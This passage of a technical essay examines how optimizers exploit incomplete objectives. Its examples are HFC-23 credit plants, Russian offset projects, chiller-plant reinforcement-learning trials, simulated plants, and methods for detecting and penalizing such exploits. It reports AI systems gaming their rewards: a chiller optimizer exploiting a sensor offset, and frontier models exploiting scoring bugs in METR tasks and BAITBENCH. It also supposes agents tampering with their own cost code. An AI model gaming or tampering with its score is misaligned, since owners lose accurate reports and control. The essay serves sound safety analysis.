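It is also unclear what the plants would have done without the scheme. At another Chinese plant, Changshu 3F, the ratio was above the plant's cap of 2.88% in each of the three years before the scheme. It then fell to 2.89–2.90%, just above the cap, so the plant was making less waste than before. Its operation counts as an exploit only if the ratio would have fallen further without the scheme, as it did at Changshu Haike when that plant had nothing to gain.

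### The World Bank's defence

The World Bank defended the method in August 2010 and, according to Szabo in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, warned against suspending it before there was an international agreement. The bank had an interest in the outcome, since a fund it managed had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the plants for €775 million. *Ethically Bankrupt* quotes and disputes three of the bank's arguments.

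- **Plants outside the scheme were dirtier, with an average waste ratio of 3.7%.** That figure is an estimate from measurements of the atmosphere and reported emissions, and its lead author told the campaigners that the team had not checked ratios at individual plants. The UN panel thought that recently built plants outside the scheme probably had lower ratios.
- **Credits did not bring in more than the refrigerant.** Before tax they probably did, even at the €6 or so that the bank's fund had agreed to pay. But China took 65% of the credit income. At €8 a credit, a Chinese plant with a ratio of 2.88% kept about €940 per tonne of HCFC-22, less than the selling price of €1,626. The bank's statement may therefore be true of income after tax. The plant still kept more from the credits than the €600 a tonne left from refrigerant sales after it had paid for raw materials.
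- **Plants that stopped at the cap were close to their technical capacity.** This may explain some cases, but it doesn't explain why a plant would stop just before its crediting year ended and restart on the day the next one began.

### Russia removes the caps

A parallel scheme, Joint Implementation, issued credits for projects in industrialized countries. It let Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compare the same plants under different rules. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that they studied four Russian plants that burned HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another strong greenhouse gas. Three had safeguards against inflated waste but later dropped them, and the fourth never had any.

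Waste gas production rose to unprecedented levels. At one plant, the SF6 waste ratio reached 16.9%, up from 2% in the past. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that at least two plants made more waste gas without making correspondingly more of their main products, so higher demand can't explain the change. The four plants earned 54 million credits.

The timing makes this stronger evidence than the two credit-free periods under the CDM. It also suggests that the CDM's caps helped, since no plant in that scheme could have earned credits at a ratio above 3%.

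### Repairing the credit formula

The CDM's board suspended the method in 2010, and the European Union banned the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). CDM Watch (2011) reported that the plants had received 288 million credits by May 2011.

Schneider's remedy was an ambitious benchmark for the waste that a plant may claim it would otherwise have emitted. The 2010 revision request proposed 0.2%, far below what any plant had achieved. Combined with the emissions accounting in the UN draft, this gives

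credits = 11,700 × (0.002 × Q − HFC-23 vented),

where Q is the output eligible for credits. A plant that makes more HFC-23 and burns it now gains nothing, while every kilogram it vents costs 11.7 credits. The scheme charges for the emission, as it should have from the start. A plant with a waste ratio of 3% that burns everything earns €187 per tonne of HCFC-22 at €8 a credit and spends about €60 on burning, so it still has a reason to take part.

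The UN draft set a weaker benchmark, 1% or the lowest monthly ratio the plant had ever achieved, whichever was lower. At 1%, most plants would have had no reason to make extra waste. But each tonne of HCFC-22 would still have earned €936 in credits, a strong reason to produce as much as the rules allowed. A plant that achieved a ratio of 0.8% for a month would have lowered its future income, so the rule would have discouraged plants from cutting waste below 1%.

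In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel argues that the underlying problem is a failure of the institution, not just the baseline. The Russian case supports him. As the host country, Russia approved the projects and issued the credits itself, so the caps lasted only as long as it wanted them.

### When is the trade legitimate?

A weight of zero may be an oversight, or it may record a decision that the quantity is too small to matter. The UN draft documents such decisions by listing each source of emissions, whether the formula includes it, and why. The formula leaves out methane and nitrous oxide from the fuel used to burn the HFC-23 because the panel assumed these emissions were very small. An optimizer that used slightly more of that fuel to destroy more HFC-23 would be making a legitimate trade.

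Like the haulier's fixed fee, such a decision covers only the range that people had in mind. The record should therefore state the largest quantity the decision covers, and someone should review it if the optimizer exceeds that quantity.

People can also consider a quantity and still misjudge it. The UN panel recognized early on that credits might encourage plants to produce more waste, so it set the two caps, but only the monitoring reports showed how the plants responded.

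### Prices or hard limits?

If a plant's owner decides that an omitted quantity matters, they can price it in the objective or set a limit on it.

A price gives the optimizer a reason to save every cubic metre of water, however much it uses, and to use water where it is worth most, as on the hot day. But the price has to be about right. Suppose water at the 10-megawatt site is worth $3 a cubic metre. If the objective charges $1.40, nearly half that value, the optimizer still chooses evaporation and uses all 20 cubic metres, as if water were free. At $1.60, it would choose dry cooling, which is the right choice when water is worth $3.

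Setting a limit doesn't require a price, only a decision about what level is unacceptable. Limits work best where harm rises suddenly. Suppose the town's well can spare 15 cubic metres an hour, and the town has to bring in anything beyond that by tanker at $20 a cubic metre. If the objective prices water at $1 a cubic metre, the site uses 20 cubic metres an hour and the town spends $100 an hour on tankers. A limit of 15 prevents this and costs the site $7.50 an hour in extra electricity.

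An optimizer gains nothing by doing better than a limit requires, and it may have to meet the limit at any cost. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does €80 of harm on any day. A plant with a limit of 100 tonnes a day might be able to cut its emissions to 90 on a quiet day for €10 a tonne, but it has no incentive to do so. On a busy day, it might have to spend €300 a tonne to get down to 100. If emissions were priced at €80 a tonne, the optimizer would make the €10 cut and skip the €300 one. The economist Martin Weitzman argued more generally in 1974 that when the cost of cutting is uncertain, limits work better if the harm from each extra unit rises steeply, and prices work better if it is roughly constant.

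An owner can put a price on ordinary use and also set a limit where serious harm begins. Neither helps with a quantity that nobody has listed, such as the NDMA in valsartan before 2018.

A limit also implies a price, which is how much the score would improve if the limit were loosened by one unit. Optimization software can usually report this figure. For the 15-cubic-metre limit, one more cubic metre of water would save $1.50 of electricity. If the town would be willing to supply it for $1, the limit is too tight.

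## What AI-run processes have shown so far

Nobody appears to have documented an AI system gaming its objective in an operating plant while every mass and energy balance closed. Tests on live plants would be the best place to find a case, but few teams have published such tests. Simulations are more common and have produced a few exploits. AI systems in other fields, especially programming, often game their scores, although they work under very different conditions.

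### The chiller trials

The best-described live tests took place at two chiller plants, one cooling several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the tests with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

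A chiller works like a large refrigerator. It moves heat from the chilled water that circulates through a building to a second loop, the condenser water. The condenser water carries the heat to a cooling tower outside, which releases it largely by evaporation.

Every five minutes, the optimizer read 50 measurements and recommended settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use over those five minutes. It also had to satisfy 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on measurements that the settings would affect, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building.

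The optimizer could always meet the 59 limits on settings because it chose those settings directly. The other 24 limits applied to measurements, which it had to forecast. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 measurements for each over the next 15 minutes. It then discarded any combination that seemed likely to break a limit, with a wider safety margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising alternative to learn from it.

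For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the optimizer and Trane's rule-based controller. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use was about 9% lower under the optimizer at one site and 13% lower at the other. Because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, savings at an average plant might be larger.

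The optimizer kept within the 24 limits about as often as the old controller did, and Luo and colleagues report no exploit.

### Colder condenser water

In some conditions, the optimizer made the condenser water colder than the old controller did. This looks wasteful because the tower has to use more power. But a chiller needs less power when it passes its heat to colder water, and the chillers saved more than the tower used. An invented example shows the trade:

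| | Old setting | Colder water |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the building (kW) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Power to the chillers (kW) | 500 | 470 |
| Power to the tower fans (kW) | 40 | 50 |
| Chillers and fans together (kW) | 540 | 520 |
| Heat leaving through the tower (kW) | 3,500 | 3,470 |

The energy balance closes in both columns because the heat leaving through the tower equals the heat from the building plus the power the chillers use. It would still close if the chillers had saved only 5 kilowatts, in which case the change would have wasted energy.

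The strategy is sound because the reward counted the power used by both the cooling tower and the chillers. An optimizer rewarded only for low tower power would have slowed the fans, and the chillers would have used more power. The best tradeoff depends on the weather, the load and the number of chillers running, so the old controller's fixed condenser temperature setpoint left room for a real gain.

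### What the reward left out

A cooling tower loses heat partly by warming the air and partly by evaporation, and colder condenser water increases evaporation's share. Suppose that share rises from 80% to 85% in the example. At 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat, the tower then evaporates about 4.4 cubic metres an hour instead of 4.2. The plant saves 20 kilowatt-hours an hour, worth $2 at $0.10 each, so the change loses money only where water is worth more than about $9 a cubic metre, which is true in few places.

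The reward covered only the chiller plant, but fans elsewhere in the building blow air over coils of chilled water. If the optimizer saves energy by supplying warmer water, each cubic metre of air loses less heat, and the fans may have to move more air. Suppose the plant draws 500 kilowatts and these fans draw 150. A 9% saving at the plant is 45 kilowatts, which the fans would cancel by using 30% more power. They would only have to run about 9% faster to do that, because fan power rises with the cube of speed.

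A limit on how warm the supplied water could be probably kept this effect small. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, the limit was 45°F (about 7°C). The thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply reading was 43°F. The optimizer learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which raised the supply reading to the limit.

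This gain was real if the chiller's thermometer read too high, because the building then received water at the temperature its managers allowed. But if the supply thermometer read too low, the water was 2°F warmer than they allowed, and the optimizer saved energy by cooling less while appearing to respect the limit. Luo and colleagues treat the strategy as a correction for poor calibration. They also show that the chiller readings jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors, which makes an error in the chiller's thermometer more likely.

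Starting and stopping a chiller too often wears it out, but the reward had no term for wear. A constraint allowed each chiller to switch on and off at most once every two hours, and a hand-written rule, not the neural networks, decided how many chillers to run. The optimizer also could not control the order in which the chillers started, which affects how evenly they wear over several weeks.

### Listing the constraints

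The constraints had to cover most of what the reward omitted. Luo and colleagues found that a manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but nobody could easily list every constraint in advance. The managers had never needed such a list, because the old controller's designers had built much of that knowledge into its rules.

The team did notice when constraints were too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the optimizer with no permitted settings, so control went back to the old system. In other cases, the old controller was taking actions that the constraints ruled out for the optimizer, and the team relaxed those constraints.

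A missing constraint is harder to notice because the optimizer keeps running and reports a saving. Regularly comparing its decisions with the old controller's, as the team did, probably helps here too, because managers are better at judging actual situations than at writing lists. Trane and the research team could also switch the optimizer off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

### Other live tests

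*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on an industrial system with heat storage and combined heat and power units. The team trained the learned controller on a calibrated simulation and then ran it on the real system for three days.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Live: rules | Live: learned |
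|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller outperformed the rule-based control on all four measures, but on the real system it did worse on all four. The live test lasted only three days, so chance may explain part of the difference. The live result was not an exploit, because the reward fell too. The controller kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, never used the second heat and power unit, and did not take advantage of changes in energy prices.

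*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports that a learned controller for a compressed-air system saved about 4% of energy compared with the installed controller. The learned controller's score balances energy use, air pressure and how often the compressors switch, and it saved energy by avoiding unnecessarily high pressure. The baseline is the strategy in use when the team collected its data, so the saving was probably calculated from recorded demand rather than measured in a live run. A live test would also need to check the pressure at the most distant machines, where it is usually lowest.

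For the live tests, including two from earlier sections, the scored quantities and the other reported measurements were:

| Plant | Length of test | What the score counted | What the team also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chiller plants | 3 months each | Chiller plant energy | 24 constrained measurements |
| Industrial energy system | 3 days | A combined reward | Cost, supply, efficiency and wear |
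| Coal boiler at Nanning | 1 to 1.5 hours per test | Combustion efficiency and NOx | Carbon in the ash, oxygen and exhaust temperature |
| Sewage works at Rennes | In continuing use | Depends on the operator's chosen mode | Electricity savings and avoided emissions |

The boiler test has the most useful extra measurement, the carbon in the ash, but it lasted only about an hour, which is too short to reveal slow damage to the boiler. The chiller trials ran long enough to cover a range of weather, but the published results leave out the energy used by the building's fans and the water used by the cooling towers.

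### Simulated plants

Some of the same researchers also built a simulated cooling plant, which they describe in Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. Its basic reward depends only on power:

r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

W is the power the plant uses, and α is a constant, about 1,000 kilowatts for industrial chillers. A plant that uses 1,000 kilowatts scores 0.5, and a plant that uses none scores 1, the maximum. The best policy depends on the constraints:

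| What the agent controls | Constraints | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chillers | None | Run none |
| Number of chillers | Must run 1 or 2 | Run 1 |
| Chiller temperature | None | Highest available |
| Number of chillers | Must run 1 or 2, with the supplied water in a set temperature range | Run 1 or 2, depending on conditions |

Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately set an easy exercise with a known answer. With no constraints, the optimizer should turn off all the cooling. When the choice was between one chiller and none, all three learning algorithms found this answer in about 100 training steps. An uncooled building is physically possible, and its energy balance closes because the heat that isn't removed warms it. The score rises while the occupants are worse off, so this is a balance-consistent exploit.

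In the second exercise, the constraint on the number of chillers stops the agent from turning everything off, but the agent still has no reason to keep anyone comfortable. The last exercise adds one by limiting the water temperature. Even then, the agent doesn't always run as few chillers as possible, because two chillers can use less power than one at high loads. Only one of the three algorithms found the best policy for this exercise.

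Weak optimizers may also miss exploits. In the Shell study, the reward was production, with no penalty for using feed up to a cap, so the best plan should have used all the feed allowed. When catalyst conditions varied, the agent consistently left some feed unused. Singh and colleagues shared the leftover feed among the reactors by hand, which raised median production from 9.04 to 9.18 tonnes a day, compared with 9.33 for a conventional solver. Because the agent missed this obvious gain, its failure to find a subtle exploit would not show that the reward was safe.

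Bloor and colleagues note that batch processes usually have an end-of-batch objective, such as quality or yield. Brandner and Lucia tested such objectives on a simulated polymerization reactor, rewarding agents for more product, shorter batches or both. Of 288 agents that controlled the reactor directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those stayed within the constraints in more than 95% of the recorded states.

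Agents that adjusted the numbers in a standard recipe did far better. On average, they finished a batch more than an hour faster than a hand-tuned recipe, and they broke no constraints. The rewards also penalized jerky control and temperature errors, but Brandner and Lucia name no term for heating or cooling energy. The faster batches are a gain only if any extra energy costs less than the time saved is worth.

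The benzene plant is the closest a language-model agent has come to an exploit in published process work. The score apparently counted recycled benzene more than once. Zeng and colleagues do not describe it this way, and the conventional methods chose about the same drum temperature.

Outside process plants, the experiments by Pan and colleagues show more clearly that learned policies can raise a proxy while lowering the true reward.

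### Why finding no exploit proves little

There have been few live tests, and the table above covers only five sites. If 45% of all AI-run plants had an exploit, inspectors who checked five randomly chosen plants perfectly would still find none about 5% of the time. If they could detect only half of the exploits, they would have the same chance of finding none even if 90% of plants had one.

Nobody has inspected the sites for exploits, and they are not a random sample because companies choose which results to publish. The people who write up a deployment often work for the firm that built or sold the software, and they are likely to fix a bad objective during development without reporting it.

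Good documentation is also rare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews deployments of reinforcement learning from video recommendations to building control, and finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Rawat accepts the chiller trials as field evidence, but does not count the cooling of Google's own data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that a learned controller ran it.

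Rawat puts the typical measured improvement over an established system at about one or two percent. A small hidden loss could cancel that gain, and few teams measure enough to rule out such a loss. In the chiller example, a 4% rise in the building fans' power would cancel a saving of just over 1% at the chiller plant.

Some of the reasons for the absence are encouraging. Companies usually let the software control only a small part of a process, limit what it can do there, and keep the old controller ready to take over. The chiller optimizer had all of these restrictions. They may have prevented exploits, but if so, we can infer little from the clean record about a plant that gives its optimizer more freedom.

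### Evidence from outside plants

Rawat describes a video encoder, developed by DeepMind, that shows how a gain can shrink when someone measures it differently. The software decides how heavily to compress each frame. Its reward was based on PSNR, which compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. Mandhane and colleagues then measured how much data the encoder saved at equal quality, using PSNR and two other measures of quality:

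| Quality measure | Data saved, best version | Data saved, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (used in the reward) | 6.28% | 4.72% |
| SSIM | 5.11% | 3.68% |
| VMAF | 1.88% | 0.53% |

When quality is measured with VMAF, which is designed to predict how good a video looks to viewers, more than two thirds of the best version's saving disappears. The encoder still improved on all three measures, so this was not an exploit. On part of YouTube's live traffic, it cut data use by an average of 4%. But reporting only PSNR would have made the encoder look much better. A plant owner can do the same kind of check with a quality test that the optimizer's score doesn't include.

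Frontier language models go further in programming tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had reached impossibly high scores on some of its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The agents that took planted shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* are a more recent example.

Much of this behaviour could not happen in the same way at a chiller plant, because an optimizer that can only choose temperatures, flows and pumps has no access to the code that calculates its score. Tampering with a score, like falsifying a sensor, also differs from gaming an objective while every mass and energy balance closes.

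Exploration is also much slower in a plant. A programming agent can often test a shortcut in seconds, whereas the chiller optimizer made 288 decisions a day, of which about 14 were experiments, and the constraints applied to those too. Training in a simulator avoids this delay, but a strategy that depends on the simulator's errors will usually fail in the real plant.

The programming results are more relevant when a language model uses a simulator to design a process or choose its settings. Such an agent may be able to read the cost formula and use general engineering knowledge to see what is missing, without much trial and error. The benzene agent that called throttling essentially "free" had noticed one cost that the formula left out. If the agent can also edit the simulation or the cost calculation, it could tamper with the score directly, as some programming agents have done.

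## Tests that go beyond balances

A strategy that passes every balance check may still be an exploit. To check, an engineer can calculate where the claimed gain comes from, whether it remains under broader accounting, and what price on the omitted quantities would cancel it. These calculations are ordinary cost accounting and mostly use figures the plant already has. The engineer can then use measurements to resolve any remaining questions.

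### Attributing the gain

A plant's score is a sum of prices times flows, so a change in the score splits exactly into one term per stream. In the four-stream plant, where the optimizer sends 3 tonnes an hour up the vent instead of to treatment, the split is:

| Stream | Change (t/h) | Proxy price (€/t) | Contribution to the gain (€/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0 | −300 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | +500 | 0 |
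| Treated waste | −3 | −50 | +150 |
| Vent | +3 | 0 | 0 |

The whole gain comes from the waste, and the tonnes missing from it reappear in an unpriced stream. Any row with a large change but no contribution to the objective should be investigated. Besides streams, the list should include stocks, catalyst life, product quality and the number of equipment starts and stops.

This gets harder when many streams move at once. Suppose the optimizer lowers the pressure and also improves a separation step:

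| Change | Feed (t/h) | Product (t/h) | Waste (t/h) | Vent (t/h) | Score (€/h) | True value (€/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pressure | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | +100 | −300 |
| Better separation | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +750 | +750 |
| Both | +1 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +850 | +450 |

As at the ammonia plant, a good change hides a bad one, because the changes together are still worth €450 an hour. To find the bad change, someone has to reverse one setting at a time, on the plant or in a good model, and see which streams move back toward their earlier values.

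Reversing settings one by one gives a clear answer only if they don't interact. Suppose lower pressure alone would raise the score by €100, a higher temperature alone by €20, and the two together by €150. The extra €30 comes from the interaction between them. Engineers can average each setting's effect over the two possible orders, which credits €115 to the pressure and €35 to the temperature. But trying every combination of ten settings would take 1,024 runs, so in practice they would have to reverse settings in groups.

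Old records may not help. At the chiller plants, the rule-based controller had varied some settings so little that neural networks trained on its data predicted energy use well while ignoring those settings. Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. A model that fails such a test can't be used to attribute a gain to anything. The team eventually trained only on data from the learning controller, although the rule-based one had supplied about ten times as much.

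### Widening the boundary and the period

The next calculation repeats the sum but counts effects on more people and over a longer period. Suppose the lower pressure makes a pump wear out in two years instead of four, and a rebuild costs €240,000. That adds €60,000 a year, or €7.50 per hour over 8,000 operating hours.

| What the account includes | Change in value (€/h) |
|---|---|
| The original score | +150 |
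| The score and pump wear | +142.50 |
| The score, pump wear and harm from the vent | −457.50 |

The sign changes when the account takes in the neighbours, which shows who is paying for the gain.

Widening the boundary can also shrink the gain, because a payment between two parties cancels out when both are inside it. Suppose the treatment contractor charges €50 a tonne but saves only €20 when a tonne doesn't arrive, because most of its costs are fixed. In an account that includes the contractor, avoiding the 3 tonnes saves €60 an hour, not €150. The owner's own saving may also shrink later if the contractor raises its fee.

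In a data center, the broader measure is the building's total electricity use for the same computing work, because even TUE does not capture current that leaks inside the chips.

The boundary can always be widened, but the added numbers become less certain each time. It is sensible to stop when nothing left outside could plausibly reverse the sign of the result. The period assessed should cover at least one full cycle of the slowest thing the change affects, such as a catalyst's life, a contract or a year's weather.

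### The break-even price

The owner may have no good figure for the harm from a vented tonne. The break-even price avoids the need for one:

break-even price = gain in score / increase in the omitted quantity

For the four-stream plant it is 150 / 3 = €50 a tonne, so the strategy is good only if venting a tonne costs everyone less than €50. A rough range for the true cost is often enough to decide:

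| Plausible cost of venting (€/t) | Net result at the low end (€/h) | Net result at the high end (€/h) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 | +135 | +60 | Keep the change |
| 80 to 400 | −90 | −1,050 | Reverse it |
| 20 to 120 | +90 | −210 | Undecided |

The decision is clear across the whole range of €80 to €400, even though its ends differ by a factor of five. With a range of €20 to €120, the owner needs better information, and the calculation shows roughly how much to pay for it. If every cost in that range is equally likely, the average is €70, so without further study the owner should reverse the change. A study that found the true cost would have a 30% chance of putting it below €50, and the plant would then gain an average of €45 an hour by keeping the change. The study is therefore worth up to €13.50 an hour, or about €108,000 a year.

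If several omitted quantities got worse, their break-even prices have to be considered together. Suppose the change also uses 10 cubic metres of water an hour. Taken alone, the water breaks even at €15 a cubic metre and the vent at €50 a tonne. If the true costs are €10 and €40, each is below its break-even price, but together they total €220 an hour against a gain of €150.

When the harm per tonne vented rises with the flow, the engineer should test each increase in flow separately, because the first extra tonne may be worth venting even when the third is not.

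### Which streams need a meter

These calculations depend on knowing how much material moved. With 1% meters on the other three streams, the vent flow calculated by difference is uncertain by about 1.35 tonnes an hour. At €200 a tonne, that is €270 an hour, more than the optimizer's reported gain. Converting each stream's uncertainty into money is a quick way to decide which streams need a meter.

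A temporary meter is often enough. A portable vent meter that reads 10% low would show a rise from 3.6 to 6.3 tonnes an hour instead of 4 to 7, making the break-even price €56 instead of €50. The meter has to run under both the old and new settings to allow a comparison. Once the meter is gone, an optimizer that keeps learning may change its strategy again. The plant can use the readings to train a soft sensor, but that sensor would need checking too.

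The rule that unmetered streams must not form a cycle sets a minimum number of permanent meters. In a connected network of U units and the surroundings, at most U streams can be unmetered without forming a cycle. A plant with N streams therefore needs at least N − U meters, or three for the four-stream plant.

To find the cheapest layout, the engineer lists the streams from most to least expensive to meter, then goes down the list and leaves each stream unmetered unless it would complete a cycle with streams already left out. This is a standard method for finding a spanning tree.

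The cheapest meter layout may be poor at catching exploits. Vents are often expensive to meter, so this layout often leaves them unmetered, but a small stream is hard to calculate accurately from large ones. If the four-stream plant could have only three meters, the feed would be the best stream to leave unmetered. Adding up the three metered outlets gives the feed to within 0.9 tonnes an hour, slightly better than a 1% feed meter. However, the company probably pays for feed by the meter reading, so it will need a feed meter and will want a fourth meter for the vent. Having all four also provides a spare equation for checking the meters against each other.

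### Trials that alternate controllers

In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of a mild month can look like the effect of a better strategy. Alternating the controllers avoids most of this problem. A daily switch gives each controller every weekday once a fortnight, because a week has an odd number of days. In the chiller trials, Luo and colleagues also matched hours by weather and load, and weighted each set of conditions by the time spent in it. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, so a trial confined to those conditions would have overstated the overall savings.

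The same trial can test for exploits with little extra work if the team also records quantities outside the objective. At a chiller plant, these might be the building's fan power, the towers' water use and the number of occupant complaints.

Small side effects take much longer to detect than a large headline saving. If daily results vary by a standard deviation s after correcting for weather, and the days are independent, a difference δ reaches two standard errors after about

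n = 8 (s / δ)²

days with each controller. With s at 6%, a 9% saving takes four days each, but a 1% rise in some other cost takes 288.

Alternating controllers also creates an accounting boundary at every handover. Suppose the plant with the oxygen tank tests an optimizer on alternate days, and a tonne always costs €50 to make. On its day, the optimizer makes nothing and delivers 20 tonnes from the tank. The next day, the old controller has to make 40 tonnes, 20 for customers and 20 to refill the tank. The recorded costs would be €0 for the optimizer and €2,000 for the old controller, although the optimizer has saved nothing.

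Recording every stock at each handover and pricing the difference corrects this, and puts both at €1,000. Dropping the first hours after a handover, as Luo and colleagues did with two hours, reduces one controller's influence on the other's results. But it would also hide any stock that the optimizer had run down and the next controller restored within those hours, such as chilled water that had been allowed to warm up. Nothing suggests that this happened in their trials.

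Alternating trials can't show which controller caused slow damage either. If the optimizer wears out a catalyst, the old controller has to use the same worn catalyst the next day, and both controllers look worse. Twin units, like the reactors at Panheel, are better for detecting this kind of damage.

### Adding a price or a limit

When an omitted quantity turns out to matter, pricing or limiting it gives the optimizer an incentive to move the loss somewhere else. Suppose the four-stream plant meters its vent and the objective charges €200 for each tonne vented, but vapour can also escape through an unmetered relief line. The plant has always vented 4 tonnes an hour. Diverting that flow to the relief line would raise the score by €800 an hour, more than five times the gain from the original exploit.

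The deposit scheme described earlier, which charges €200 extra on each tonne of feed and refunds it on each tonne that leaves through a meter, covers every unmetered route without anyone having to list them. But under that scheme the plant earns €150 for each tonne of treated waste, so an optimizer that can add free water to the waste will do so. The balance still closes, because the water both enters and leaves. The deposit therefore has to apply to every inlet, including water. Even then, it doesn't cover noise, wear or a change in what a stream contains.

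*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to penalize side effects automatically, without anyone having to list them. The agent gets an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, and loses some of it if its current actions make those tasks harder. This reward alone would encourage the agent to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, so the method ignores tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. In small grid worlds, the method avoided side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions.

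In a plant, such a penalty might protect a catalyst or an emergency reserve, because using them up reduces what the plant can do later. It probably wouldn't discourage venting the vapour, which harms the neighbours but leaves the plant as capable as before.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Another approach accepts that the written objective is incomplete and asks what its author probably meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks an objective because it produces good behaviour in the conditions the designer had in mind. In symbols,

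P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote down, and w* is the list the designer intended. φ̃ denotes the average outcomes of optimizing w̃ in the design conditions, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given w̃. Two lists that would have led to the same behaviour in the design conditions count as about equally likely to be the intended one, whichever the designer wrote.

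Suppose engineers set the vent price to zero in the four-stream plant's objective when a fixed valve held the vent at 4 tonnes an hour. Any price would have produced the same operation, so their choice of zero isn't evidence of how much harm venting does. If the valve later becomes adjustable, the software should treat the vent price as unknown. If venting could cost anywhere from €0 to €400 a tonne, the exploit could lose as much as €1,050 an hour, and a cautious optimizer would keep the vent flow unchanged or ask the owner.

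Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot that had to reach a target. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and targets, but the test map was 5% lava. A robot that planned for the worst plausible weights entered the lava less often than one that took the objective literally, even when it had no lava category and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the known types. A plant that feeds its optimizer a few calculated indicators instead of raw measurements could lose information in the same way.

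The main drawback of planning for the worst is that it also avoids good surprises. The paper acknowledges that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and suggests using the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. For the plant, a good question would be whether venting a tonne costs more than €50, the break-even price.

The designer can also supply more evidence of the intended objective at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each environment, then combines them by treating each as an observation of the true objective. It reports that this takes designers less work and gives better results. Plant engineers could similarly write one objective for summer and another for winter.

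### Staying close to a trusted policy

A plant can also penalize its optimizer for moving away from how trusted operators ran it. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the share of time that the new policy spends in each combination of state and action, μ, with the trusted policy's share, μ₀. The optimizer maximizes

score − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1 and λ = σ√(1 − r²).

The score's standard deviation under the trusted policy is σ, and its correlation with the true reward is r. A higher correlation makes the penalty smaller. The squared share is divided by μ₀, so the penalty is large for doing something the operators rarely did, and anything they never did is forbidden.

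Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in score exceeds the penalty, the true reward has risen too. This holds only if r is right. The table shows median true rewards from their simulations, where higher is better. It compares this penalty with one that looks only at which actions the policy chooses in a given state:

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
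|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented reward hacking in all four cases. For traffic and blood glucose it captured about 85% of the possible improvement, but for the pandemic only 11%. Penalizing only actions works less well because small differences can add up. Slightly less insulin at each dose looks harmless but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A plant that drains a tank a little faster every hour would have the same problem.

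These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A plant owner who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and choose the strength differently. They train the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and pick the value of r that gives the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose, so there is no obvious default.

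Their policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. They also found that the neural network the earlier method uses to estimate the penalty had too little training, so the policies still visited situations that the trusted policy never had. More training reduced this considerably.

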